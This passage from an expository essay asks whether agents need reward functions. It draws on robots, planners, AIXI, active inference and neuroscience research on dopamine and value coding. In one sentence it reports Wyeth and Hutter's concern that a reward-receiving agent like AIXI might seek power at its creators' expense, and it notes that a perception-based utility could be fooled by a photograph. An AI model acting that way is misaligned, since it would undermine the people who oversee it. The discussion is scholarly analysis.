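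The actions of Brooks's robot depend on its sensor readings and on fixed rules about which layer overrides which. The robot doesn't learn, so Brooks improved it by testing and correcting each layer before he added the next. He must have had some standard for good wandering, but the robot itself contains no score for it.

Such a robot has no built-in reward, but it can't adjust to changes its designer did not foresee. If someone swapped the wires to its left and right wheels, it would keep steering into walls. It therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, as the thermostat does. Learning does not always require a reward either. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) mention a robot design called Distributed Adaptive Control, which learns both a model of its surroundings and a policy without reward signals.

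### Planners with a goal to reach

A planner has a description of a goal and a model of what its actions do. It can search forwards from its current state or backwards from the goal. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the backward method with a trip to the grocery store. To be at the store, a person needs to drive there, and to drive there, they should first put their shoes on.

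The agent follows a plan and changes it when it gets new information about the world. The test "is this the goal?" partly replaces a reward, because it specifies which outcome the agent should reach. If the owner changes the goal from the shop to the library, the agent's next plan changes too, just as the chess program plays differently when someone reverses its scores.

But a yes-or-no test contains less information than a reward function. Suppose one route reaches the shop before closing time nine times in ten, and another reaches it eight times in ten but uses half the petrol. The test can't settle which is better. The planner needs numerical values for arriving on time and for the petrol used, and those values amount to a reward function. The test is enough if every action has only one possible result and any route that reaches the shop in time is acceptable.

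### Systems that imitate

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and uses those probabilities to pick one. Its training up to that point adjusts its parameters using the gradient of a loss, which measures how well the model predicted a text. The loss does not measure the effects of the model's words, and the finished model does not use it to choose them.

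Suppose that in a chess position 60 per cent of recorded players move a knight and 40 per cent move a bishop, although the bishop move wins more often. A model trained to predict the recorded moves will choose the knight about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a program rewarded for winning would learn to prefer the bishop. One can rewrite the first model's loss as a reward for matching the records, but that reward still would not favour winning.

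A system trained to imitate human writing can act purposefully. If it continues a letter of complaint, it will probably argue for a refund, because the people who wrote such letters wanted refunds. If it had access to an email account, it could pursue one. So a system can act towards a purpose even if neither it nor its training includes a reward for achieving that purpose. This is weaker evidence that purpose can arise without any reward at all, because the purpose came from people, who may have reward functions.

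### AIXI with a utility instead of a reward

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. At each step it considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict its history. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted average of total reward across the programs, assuming it also plans its later actions well.

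AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of what it perceives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received, so they looked for a version whose goals a user could specify. In their version, the environment sends only observations, and the agent scores whole histories with a utility function. Its beliefs still come from weighted programs. Earlier researchers had proposed particular utility functions, such as Laurent Orseau's for agents that seek knowledge.

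Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and a press at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always increases the value of a press (0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100), but an agent that never presses gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to utility.

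The designer must also decide what a history is worth if it stops. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all. This could mean that the agent dies, or merely that the program makes no further predictions. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can safely take 1 point at each step, or try for 2 points with an even chance that the history stops first. Points have a weight of one half at the first step, one quarter at the second, and so on.

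Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if stopping means death and no more points. If the agent instead assumes that the history continues in the worst possible way, which here means 1 point at every later step, taking the risk is worth 4/3 and beats playing safe.

Utility-based AIXI still has something that functions as a reward, because its utility function guides every action. It has no external reward signal that the agent could seize, but the utility function scores only what the agent does and perceives. If seeing a tidy room scores highly, a photograph of one held in front of the camera may score just as well.

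### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, attempts to do without reward. It starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states. Fish, for example, are rarely found out of water because they soon die there. To stay alive, an animal must therefore avoid surprise, which the theory defines as −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability of an observation o under the animal's model of the world. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

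Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of an observation. The agent instead reduces a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)] − log P(o)

Here z stands for the hidden causes of the observation, and Q for the agent's beliefs about them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. An equivalent formula lets the agent calculate F without knowing either term separately. Perception reduces F by improving the beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the agent observes.

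People often object that an agent trying to avoid surprise would do best to sit in a dark room. Friston and colleagues reply that this works only for a while, because the agent would eventually become dehydrated, which is a surprising state for an animal. This uses "surprising" in an unusual sense. A man lost in a desert may correctly predict that he will be thirsty tomorrow, but the theory can explain why he looks for water only if his model still assigns thirst a low probability.

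### Expected free energy

To choose between plans, the agent has to evaluate observations it has not yet made. Most versions of the theory use expected free energy, G, which *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) rearranges into expected value and expected information gain:

G = −E[log C(o)] − expected information gain

C is the preference distribution, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. The agent favours plans with a low G, so it seeks preferred observations and information.

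Suppose C assigns a probability of 0.9 to food and 0.1 to no food. The agent can pull one of three levers, once. It knows that the first delivers food half the time and the second 70 per cent of the time. The third is new, and is equally likely to deliver food always or never.

| Lever | Expected log-preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, pays 50% | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Known, pays 70% | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
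| New, pays always or never | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The agent tries the new lever. If C gave food a probability of 0.99, however, G would be 1.39 for the known 70 per cent lever and 1.61 for the new one, so the agent would choose the known lever, which has the lower G. Information has less effect on the agent's choice when its preference for food is stronger.

In this formula, log C(o) does the work of a reward. It gives each observation a number, and the agent looks for observations with high numbers. If someone swapped the 0.9 and the 0.1, the agent would start avoiding food. Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, state that log-preferences can be read as reward functions and the reverse. To turn a reward R into preferences, we set

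C(o) ∝ e^(βR(o))

where β measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding observations. Taking the logarithm gives βR(o) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect which plan is best.

The information term is harder to derive from the theory's starting point. Supporters often say that an agent that minimises free energy now must also minimise expected free energy in the future. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues that a true extension of free energy into the future would still have to set an upper limit on surprise. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that expected free energy does not meet the conditions for such an extension, though another quantity does. If so, an agent's curiosity needs a justification beyond avoiding surprise.

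### A car that learned without reward

Friston and colleagues argued against the need for reward in 2009 using a standard reinforcement learning problem. A car has to park on top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

The experimenters first specified where they wanted the car to end up, as a probability distribution centred on the hilltop. They then adjusted the forces in a training environment until these carried the car there without its engine. For 16 trials, the agent could not control the car. Random pushes moved the car around, the artificial forces returned it to the top, and the agent learned to predict these movements.

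Next, the experimenters removed the artificial forces, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The agent still expected to move as it had in training, and it used the engine to make its predictions come true. The car backed up the opposite slope, then climbed the hill and stayed at the top, even when an unexpected force, like a strong wind, pushed against it.

Friston and colleagues conclude that reward, value and utility are unnecessary for such behaviour. The trained agent prefers the hilltop only in the sense that it learned to expect to be there. Its prediction error is a kind of cost, because its actions reduce it, but the same rule would have kept the car in the valley if training had always left it there. The experimenters' distribution made the hilltop the goal. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution contains an implicit cost function, and that a critic could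 say the experimenters had done "all the hard work". They reply that they had a desired state in mind and the agent did not.

This reply fairly describes the agent, which resembles a skilled imitator that also corrects its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the method can do without a standard of success. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a later agent solved a similar problem almost immediately, but only after receiving a cost function. That agent did not need to learn a value function, but it still needed a reward, in the form of the cost function.

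### When active inference maximises reward

An agent that minimises expected free energy (G) does not always maximise reward. If it can observe states directly, an uncertain future state counts as potential information, and G becomes the divergence between the states it expects and its preferred distribution of states, C. The agent therefore tries to match C. Suppose C gives being fed a probability of 0.9. A lever that feeds the agent nine times in ten matches C exactly and has a G of 0, while one that always feeds it has a G of 0.11. The agent chooses the first lever, even though it provides food less often.

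This odd preference disappears as β grows. If C assigns a probability of 0.999 to being fed, G is 0.001 for the reliable lever and 0.37 for the other. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β tends to infinity, the fixed sequence of actions with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward of any such sequence. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most open. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world.

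Even in this limit, the standard version of active inference guarantees the best choice only when the agent plans one step ahead, because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose door A leads to a red room or a blue room, with equal probability. The left button releases a treasure in the red room, and the right button does so in the blue room. Door B gives a 60 per cent chance of the same treasure with no further choice. Any fixed sequence through door A, such as "A, then left", succeeds half the time, so the agent takes door B. Its evaluation leaves out the option of looking at the room before choosing a button, which would let it succeed every time.

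A newer version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. It takes door A. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, it finds the policy with the most reward over any finite number of steps if the agent's beliefs about hidden states are exact. The published version usually approximates those beliefs.

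### A dispute about mechanism or about words?

Much of the dispute over whether active inference uses reward is about words. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, notes that the theory calls preferences "beliefs", such as an animal's belief that it will be fed. Ordinary beliefs change with evidence. If an animal still believes it will be fed after a week without food, and this belief makes it hunt, the belief works as a desire. The mathematics also separates desires from ordinary beliefs. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) points out that, in the version with expected free energy, prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of the agent's model of the world.

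*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) reformulates active inference without expected free energy. On Kenny's account, an animal predicts its future sensations much as a language model predicts text, then acts to make the predictions come true, so it needs no separate notion of goals or rewards. But Kenny also requires the predicted sensations to be typical of an animal whose body is in a steady, healthy state. This requirement functions as a preference, because an animal that predicted only from past experience could just as well predict illness.

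Engineers still have to choose a goal when they give an agent preferences instead of a reward function. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), putting preferences inside the agent's model avoids a separate stage of reward design. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) show how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid in a few steps. When the preferences included a definite target for each step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With only a final target, agents made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Designers who use reward shaping face a similar choice.

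Other differences do concern mechanism. Active inference agents always have a model of the world, so the two-button program, which learned directly from reward, could not be an active inference agent. These agents also seek information even when it has no further use. If the pull in the lever example is the agent's last, learning about the new lever cannot help it get food later. The active inference agent still pulls the new lever, while an agent that cares only about food pulls the 70 per cent lever.

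An engineer could make a reward maximiser do the same by adding a bonus for information. In sophisticated inference, each step's contribution to G depends only on the agent's current beliefs and its action, so the negative of that contribution can serve as a Markov reward if the state includes those beliefs. The two frameworks can therefore describe the same agent, and the remaining dispute is whether a particular animal or program values information for its own sake. An experiment with a last pull could help settle that, but a formula that only redescribes behaviour could not. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) similarly warns that being able to write a system's surprise as a free energy is no evidence that the system minimises free energy.

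### What definitions of agency require

Many definitions of "agent" do not mention reward, so they do not explicitly exclude agents without a reward function. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) discusses a well-known definition in which agents control themselves, perceive their environment, persist over time, adapt to change and take on goals. The planner meets these conditions if it can update its map. The definition does not specify what it takes to have a goal, including whether a goal must come with a score.

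In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) leave goals out of their definition of an agent as well. They count a system as an agent if its internal state does not completely determine its actions, its actions affect what happens next, and predicting outcomes from actions is easier or harder than inferring actions from outcomes. They tested the definition on simulated running robots that had been trained with reinforcement learning but no longer learned from reward, and counted them as agents.

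This definition seems both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a machine presses one of four buttons at random, and two turn a lamp on while the other two turn it off. The machine has a choice, its choice determines whether the lamp is on, and you can't tell from the lamp which of two buttons it pressed. It meets all three conditions, although it is pursuing nothing. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails the first condition, however well it plays.

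Some accounts define agency without reward but use reward functions to measure it. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines agency as a balance between curiosity and the ability to influence the future. It measures how agentic a system is by comparing a reward function that fits the system's behaviour with one for an ideal agent, after removing differences that do not matter, such as those from potential-based shaping.

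Other philosophers and biologists think a reward function can count against a system being an agent. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, act on them, and do so according to its own norms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* concludes that a program whose reward function comes from an engineer has only "borrowed" norms and is hardly an agent in its own right. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a better claim to being an agent, because it will die if it fails. But this standard gives no way to tell a borrowed norm from an agent's own. Newborn babies don't choose to find milk rewarding, yet few people would say their hunger is borrowed.

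## Does the brain learn from a reward signal?

Milk can change what a baby does next only if it triggers a signal that changes the baby's brain. Since the 1990s the leading candidate for this signal has been dopamine. A small group of neurons deep in the brain releases this chemical into many other regions, and the activity of many of these neurons closely resembles the reward prediction error, which learning programs use to correct their value estimates. But some dopamine signals seem to have little to do with reward.

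### The prediction error in numbers

Suppose an animal sees a light and then gets a drop of juice, which gives a reward of 1, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. The error r + γV(s′) − V(s) changes as the animal learns.

| Situation | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no warning | no light | +1 |
| Light, then juice, halfway through learning | +0.5 | +0.5 |
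| Light, then juice, after learning | +1 | 0 |
| Light, then no juice, after learning | +1 | −1 |

An animal that expects nothing gets an error of +1 from the juice. Once the light reliably predicts the juice, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The error of +1 now comes at the light, because nothing predicts the light. If the juice does not arrive after the light, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

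Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they responded to the light instead. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped well below its normal rate when the juice should have come. The drop came more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened since then to prompt it, so the neurons' activity must have depended on an internal prediction of when the juice was due.

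The match was striking but incomplete. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. The neurons also fired the first few times the monkeys saw an unfamiliar object, whether or not a reward followed.

### From correlation to cause

Recordings cannot show that the signal causes learning. To test that, researchers used an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the light and a sound together before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. This happens because the light already predicts the food, so the prediction error is zero and there is no error to drive learning about the sound.

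An artificial error should therefore make the rat learn about the sound. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, which carried a light-sensitive protein. The rats learned about a cue that blocking would normally have made them ignore. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the study an "instant classic" and also cites experiments in which switching dopamine neurons off had the effect of a negative error.

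A burst of dopamine may teach an animal what to do only indirectly. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) trained mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction led to a particular tone 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. After the tone, a mouse could lick a spout to receive one second of dopamine stimulation, but no food or drink. The mice kept track of which direction was better. In the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, the activity of about a fifth of the recorded neurons followed the estimated value of turning left or right.

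The mice were working for the tone. They sometimes didn't collect the stimulation, and this made no difference to their next choice. In another version, the stimulation came immediately after a correct choice. When the experimenters then removed the tone, performance collapsed, although the mice still got the stimulation. The dopamine had apparently made the tone valuable, and the mice had then learned from the tone which way to turn. Natural rewards may work more directly, because they also activate dopamine neurons that this experiment did not stimulate.

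The case that prediction errors cause learning is weaker for people than for rats and mice, because the experiments that switched dopamine neurons on and off with light used rodents. Evidence from humans is less direct. One study that Dudhabhate and Costa cite measured dopamine in the human striatum from one fraction of a second to the next and found a mixture of two errors, one about the reward a person received and one about the reward they could have had by choosing differently. The formula above contains only the first. Another study linked people's pursuit of rewards to prediction errors that depended on dopamine.

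### Dopamine that strengthens repetition

A person who has moved house may still turn towards the old address on the way home from work. Reward explains how she learned the route, but not why she still takes it when it no longer leads home. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that could help explain such habits.

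The mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and earned a reward by going to one port if most were high and to another if most were low. When the experimenters temporarily silenced the tail of the striatum, the region at its back, trained mice performed worse. Silencing a different part of the striatum had no such effect. Mice that lost the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly than normal mice and never became as good at the task. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply that region caused similar problems.

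Dopamine in the tail of the striatum hardly responded to reward, and a reward that was bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. Dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This rise shrank over training, even after the experimenters allowed for changes in how the mice moved. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger signal again.

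Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the gap between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. If a mouse goes left after expecting to do so with probability 0.5, the error is 0.5. If the probability was 0.95, the error is only 0.05.

To test whether the signal teaches anything, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice left the central port, on trials where the sound favoured one particular side. Over a session, the mice became more inclined to choose that side, although the stimulation did not bias their choices on the trials when it happened. Stimulation had no effect on choices if it came later, when the mice learned whether they had been right, and the mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. The stimulation therefore seems to have strengthened the link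 between a sound and an action without making anything more rewarding.

Such a signal cannot find the right answer by itself. Suppose a mouse goes left half the time when it hears a high tone, expects to do so with probability 0.5, and corrects this expectation by a tenth of each error. Going left raises the expectation to 0.55, and going right lowers it to 0.45. On average nothing changes, and any drift is as likely to favour the wrong port as the right one. Now suppose that learning from reward has already brought the mouse to go left 80 per cent of the time. The average change is then

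0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.03

so the expectation starts to catch up with the behaviour and reinforces it.

Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model behaved the same way. It kept choosing at random when it had only the action error, learned the task when it had only the reward error, and learned faster when it had both. The results in mice also fitted this account. Interfering with the tail's output made no significant difference early in training, and the effect began to grow steadily only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

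"Value-free" therefore describes the signal better than the habit. Reward isn't part of the action error, but the error usually strengthens an action that reward had already selected. Similarly, the two-button program kept pressing the better button after its engineer had switched off the reward. A brain that stores old solutions this way doesn't have to relearn them whenever rewards fluctuate, but it sometimes repeats an action that no longer brings reward.

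Other researchers have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud noises, and they interpret this response as an error in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in their mice, but stimulating dopamine there did not make the animals avoid anything. They suggest that one group of neurons may carry the threat signal and another the action error. In monkeys, the dopamine neurons that supply the matching region also do not respond to differences in reward, and they fire before eye movements to the opposite side. Links between sights and actions in that region can last more than 100 days without reward. Earlier researchers interpreted the monkeys' signal as a response to what the animals saw. Nobody has yet tested whether it is an action error, or whether humans have one.

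### Errors about cues with no value

Animals also learn which events go together when none of them brings a reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed rats to pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. The rats got no food and had no task. Since the reward was 0 and the rats had no reason to expect any, the formula gives an error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for every cue.

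Yet at first all four cues triggered dopamine release in two parts of the striatum. The responses faded with repetition, which could mean only that the cues were no longer new. But responses to B and D, the cues that another cue predicted, faded faster and further than responses to A and C.

Two further groups of rats helped explain the difference. When the experimenters reversed the order, so that B came before A, the response to B returned at once. B was still familiar, but nothing predicted it any more. When they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C, the response to these cues also returned, but took a few seconds to develop.

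The swap is especially hard to reconcile with a single reward signal. The formula could still explain the first two cases if rats find new cues slightly rewarding. A would then come to predict the small reward of B, and B would produce a smaller error after A than on its own. But D had the same history as B and should have been worth the same, so replacing one with the other would leave the error at zero. The rats' dopamine changed because the wrong cue had arrived, even though neither cue was worth more.

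Later, the experimenters paired B with food. Dopamine at the same sites then followed the pattern in the table, shifting from the food to the cue. In a final test, rats with normal brain function looked for food more often during A than during C, although A had never come before food. They had apparently combined the facts that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

One result from that final test fit less neatly. A and C triggered similar amounts of dopamine in the normal rats, although the rats behaved differently towards them and earlier single-neuron recordings had shown a difference. Costa and colleagues also accept that the signal could reflect how noticeable a cue is, if being unexpected makes a cue more noticeable. That interpretation still requires the brain to compare each cue with a prediction, so it describes largely the same mechanism under a different name.

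### Does the brain put a value on things?

If dopamine carries errors about reward, the brain presumably has some measure of reward to compare with its predictions. Many neuroscientists also think that the brain gives every option, from fruit to free time, a number on a single scale and chooses the highest. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally does this. Researchers have most often reported such numbers in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. By "value" Hayden and Niv mean the worth of a single item, which corresponds to a reward in reinforcement learning, not to a value function.

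They point out most choices don't require such a scale. Someone who needs to get across town will take a car over an orange without working out what either is worth. A person looking for a flat can compare prices first, and look at size only if the prices are similar. In laboratory studies, people tend to compare one feature across all the options instead of adding up everything about one option before moving on to the next.

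The neural evidence can also be interpreted in other ways. A valuable option attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigor will seem to track value. In the study that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. That response looks like the result of a comparison, whereas values on a common scale would have to be the inputs to one.

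Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns a policy directly, as the policy-gradient programs described earlier do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks the third action, which is one of the two best, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

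Experiments offer some support for this. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward. A policy learner of the type Williams named REINFORCE fitted their behaviour better than a value learner with the same number of adjustable parameters. The mice with the wheel were less informative, because value and policy models fitted their choices about equally well.

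Hayden and Niv also describe a 2015 experiment in which people learned about two pairs of options, one that sometimes brought rewards and one that sometimes brought punishments. If the first two options win a point 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and the other two lose a point 25 and 75 per cent of the time, the worse winning option is worth 0.25 points on average and the better losing option −0.25. Offered a choice between two such options, people tended to pick the losing one. A policy learner would do the same, since it had learned to favour that option and avoid the other.

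This is good evidence against a fixed scale, but it does not rule out value altogether. A learner that measured each option against the average for its pair would rate the winning option at 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and the losing one at −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, so it would make the same mistake. Policy-gradient learning with a baseline also subtracts an average.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, offers two replies about policy learning. The first is that a policy which maximises reward conveys information about value, because it shows which actions are best. This is true but doesn't help much, since the juice example shows that the policy may convey little else. The second, more convincing reply is that a policy learner strengthens or weakens its actions according to the total reward that follows them, and to produce that total it must put food, safety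 and everything else on one scale. The animal then uses a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it chooses.

Hayden and Niv partly anticipate this. They accept that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards that can be added up, but they don't think those rewards have to be consistent across situations. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. If Hayden and Niv are right, an animal may choose without consulting any values, but it still needs some reward signal to learn its policy.

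Other replies appeal to evidence from the brain. Sripada cites imaging studies in which activity in certain human brain regions rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and other goods, and predicts how people will trade one for another. Hayden and Niv's worry about attention applies here too, because people probably attend more closely to whatever they would pay more for. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports that value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys and other primates respond the same way whatever the alternatives, which contradicts Hayden and Niv's reading of the evidence. It adds that electrical stimulation has shown that the region affects choices, and *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* concludes the same. But stimulation could also change choices if the neurons encoded preferences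 or the identity of the options rather than value.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports a stricter test. The continuity axiom guarantees a break-even point between a gamble and a certain prize. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml of juice for certain and a gamble with a 63 per cent chance of 0.6 ml and a tiny sip otherwise. A neuron that encodes value should then respond equally to both, although the amounts and probabilities differ. In two macaques, neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded in line with each animal's own break-even points. They did so even when the monkey had no choice to make, so they were not simply registering a decision.

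This is strong evidence that some neurons combine probability and amount into one number. It doesn't show that the number covers different kinds of goods, because every reward was a liquid. Hayden and Niv had asked for a different test, in which two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had done this.

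### One error signal or several

Supporters of the original theory have found ways to explain many findings that seem to conflict with it. In 2013, for example, researchers found that dopamine in part of the striatum rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. The formula can produce this ramp if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons also respond when an animal gets a different reward of the same size as the one it expected. To explain this, theorists have proposed several parallel reward errors, one for each feature of the reward.

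Dudhabhate and Costa think that learning about neutral cues cannot be absorbed in this way. They list several rival theories, in which dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, what caused a reward, or errors in predictions of any kind. They expect researchers to either improve the original framework considerably or abandon it. Costa also led the experiment with the neutral cues, so he is not impartial, but their review is fair to the older theory. They call the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and note that the theory still works well in tasks simple enough for its formula to solve.

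None of the newer signals could replace the reward error. An action error strengthens whatever an animal already does, and an error about neutral cues teaches it which cue follows which without giving it a reason to prefer anything. The reward error cannot link two neutral cues, because it stays at zero while they are presented. The rats that looked for food during cue A seem to have needed both kinds of learning, one to connect A with B and the other to make B worth acting on.

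## Do humans have a reward function, and is it what they want?

In the experiment with neutral cues, cue B began to matter to the rats after the experimenters paired it with food. The rats had either acquired a new reward or only learned that an old one was coming. The same question arises for people, since nobody is born wanting money, good exam results or a promotion. The answer depends on the meaning of "reward function", and two meanings are in common use.

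### An innate rule or a list of ends

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, uses "reward function" to mean whatever supplies the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. He thinks that in people this is an innate rule that trains the rest of the brain. In *Reward Function Design*, he summarizes the rule as pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are various social drives.

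*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) starts from planning. A planner has to know what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and Rigoli calls these values the reward function. For example, someone in a kitchen might give the fridge a value of 0 and the chocolate inside it a value of 10. She values the chocolate for itself, as an end, and the fridge only as a means to it. Rigoli asks whether all ends are innate or whether people can acquire new ones.

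People can acquire new rewards in Rigoli's sense if they can come to value for its own sake something they didn't care about before. Under Byrnes's definition, what they acquire is part of the value function, not a new reward. Singh and colleagues match psychologists' terms to those of reinforcement learning. Primary rewards, which evolution built in, correspond to the reward function. Secondary rewards, which an animal learns because they predict primary ones, correspond to the value function.

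Rigoli anticipates the objection that a learned value cannot, by definition, be part of a reward function. He finds this definition too strict because it would rule out learned reward functions without considering the evidence. Rejecting it is reasonable for his purposes, but he and Byrnes could then agree about every fact and still disagree about whether people acquire new rewards. The factual question is how far a learned value can become independent of the innate rewards that produced it.

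### When a signal becomes an end

Rigoli's best evidence comes from an experiment that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so they stopped wanting the sugar water. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. If they had wanted the cue only as a route to sugar water, they should not have pressed the lever.

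A program with a fixed reward function would do the same. After a press, it updates its estimate of the value of pressing, using the prediction error r + γV(cue) − V(press). The press brings no food, so r is 0. Suppose the cue still has a value of 0.8 from before the sickness, pressing has a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, so the program learns to press. The sickness never lowered the cue's value, because the cue was absent when the rats got sick. The experiment therefore shows that a learned value can persist after the reason for it is gone, but not that the rule that trains the brain has changed.

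A cue's value can depend even less on food if the cue was never paired with food directly. In an experiment by Rescorla that Rigoli also describes, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue, with no food in this second stage. After the experimenters spoiled the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the animals valued the tone purely for itself and the visual cue partly as a means. Nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value, as Parkinson's rats worked for their cue.

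Learned rewards usually lose their appeal if the innate reward stops following them, although the appeal may return in a different place. Psychologists can use this to tell learned rewards from innate ones. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Exploring stays appealing even when food doesn't follow it, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to other rewards. Most psychologists therefore gave up the idea that curiosity is a by-product of hunger and thirst.

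Rigoli suggests that curiosity might count as acquired, because a child values a toy for being new and loses interest as it grows familiar. But an innate rule that rewards whatever is new would produce the same pattern, because the toy can become familiar without the rule changing.

### Wanting what others want

People also seem to acquire goals by watching each other. In one study that Rigoli describes, children aged three to five got a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly. The discs improved their performance only after they had watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children had done to earn them.

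Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning and considers it different from learning by association, since the discs had never come with food or praise. He considers this study and others like it the most compelling evidence so far for imitative incentive learning. The evidence is suggestive, but the children may have wanted discs to be like the others, and Rigoli considers the wish for social bonds innate.

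Byrnes favours an explanation of that sort. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that people do not copy everyone. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. That pattern fits a social drive that gives some people's choices more weight, and would be odd if people simply adopted any goal they saw someone pursue.

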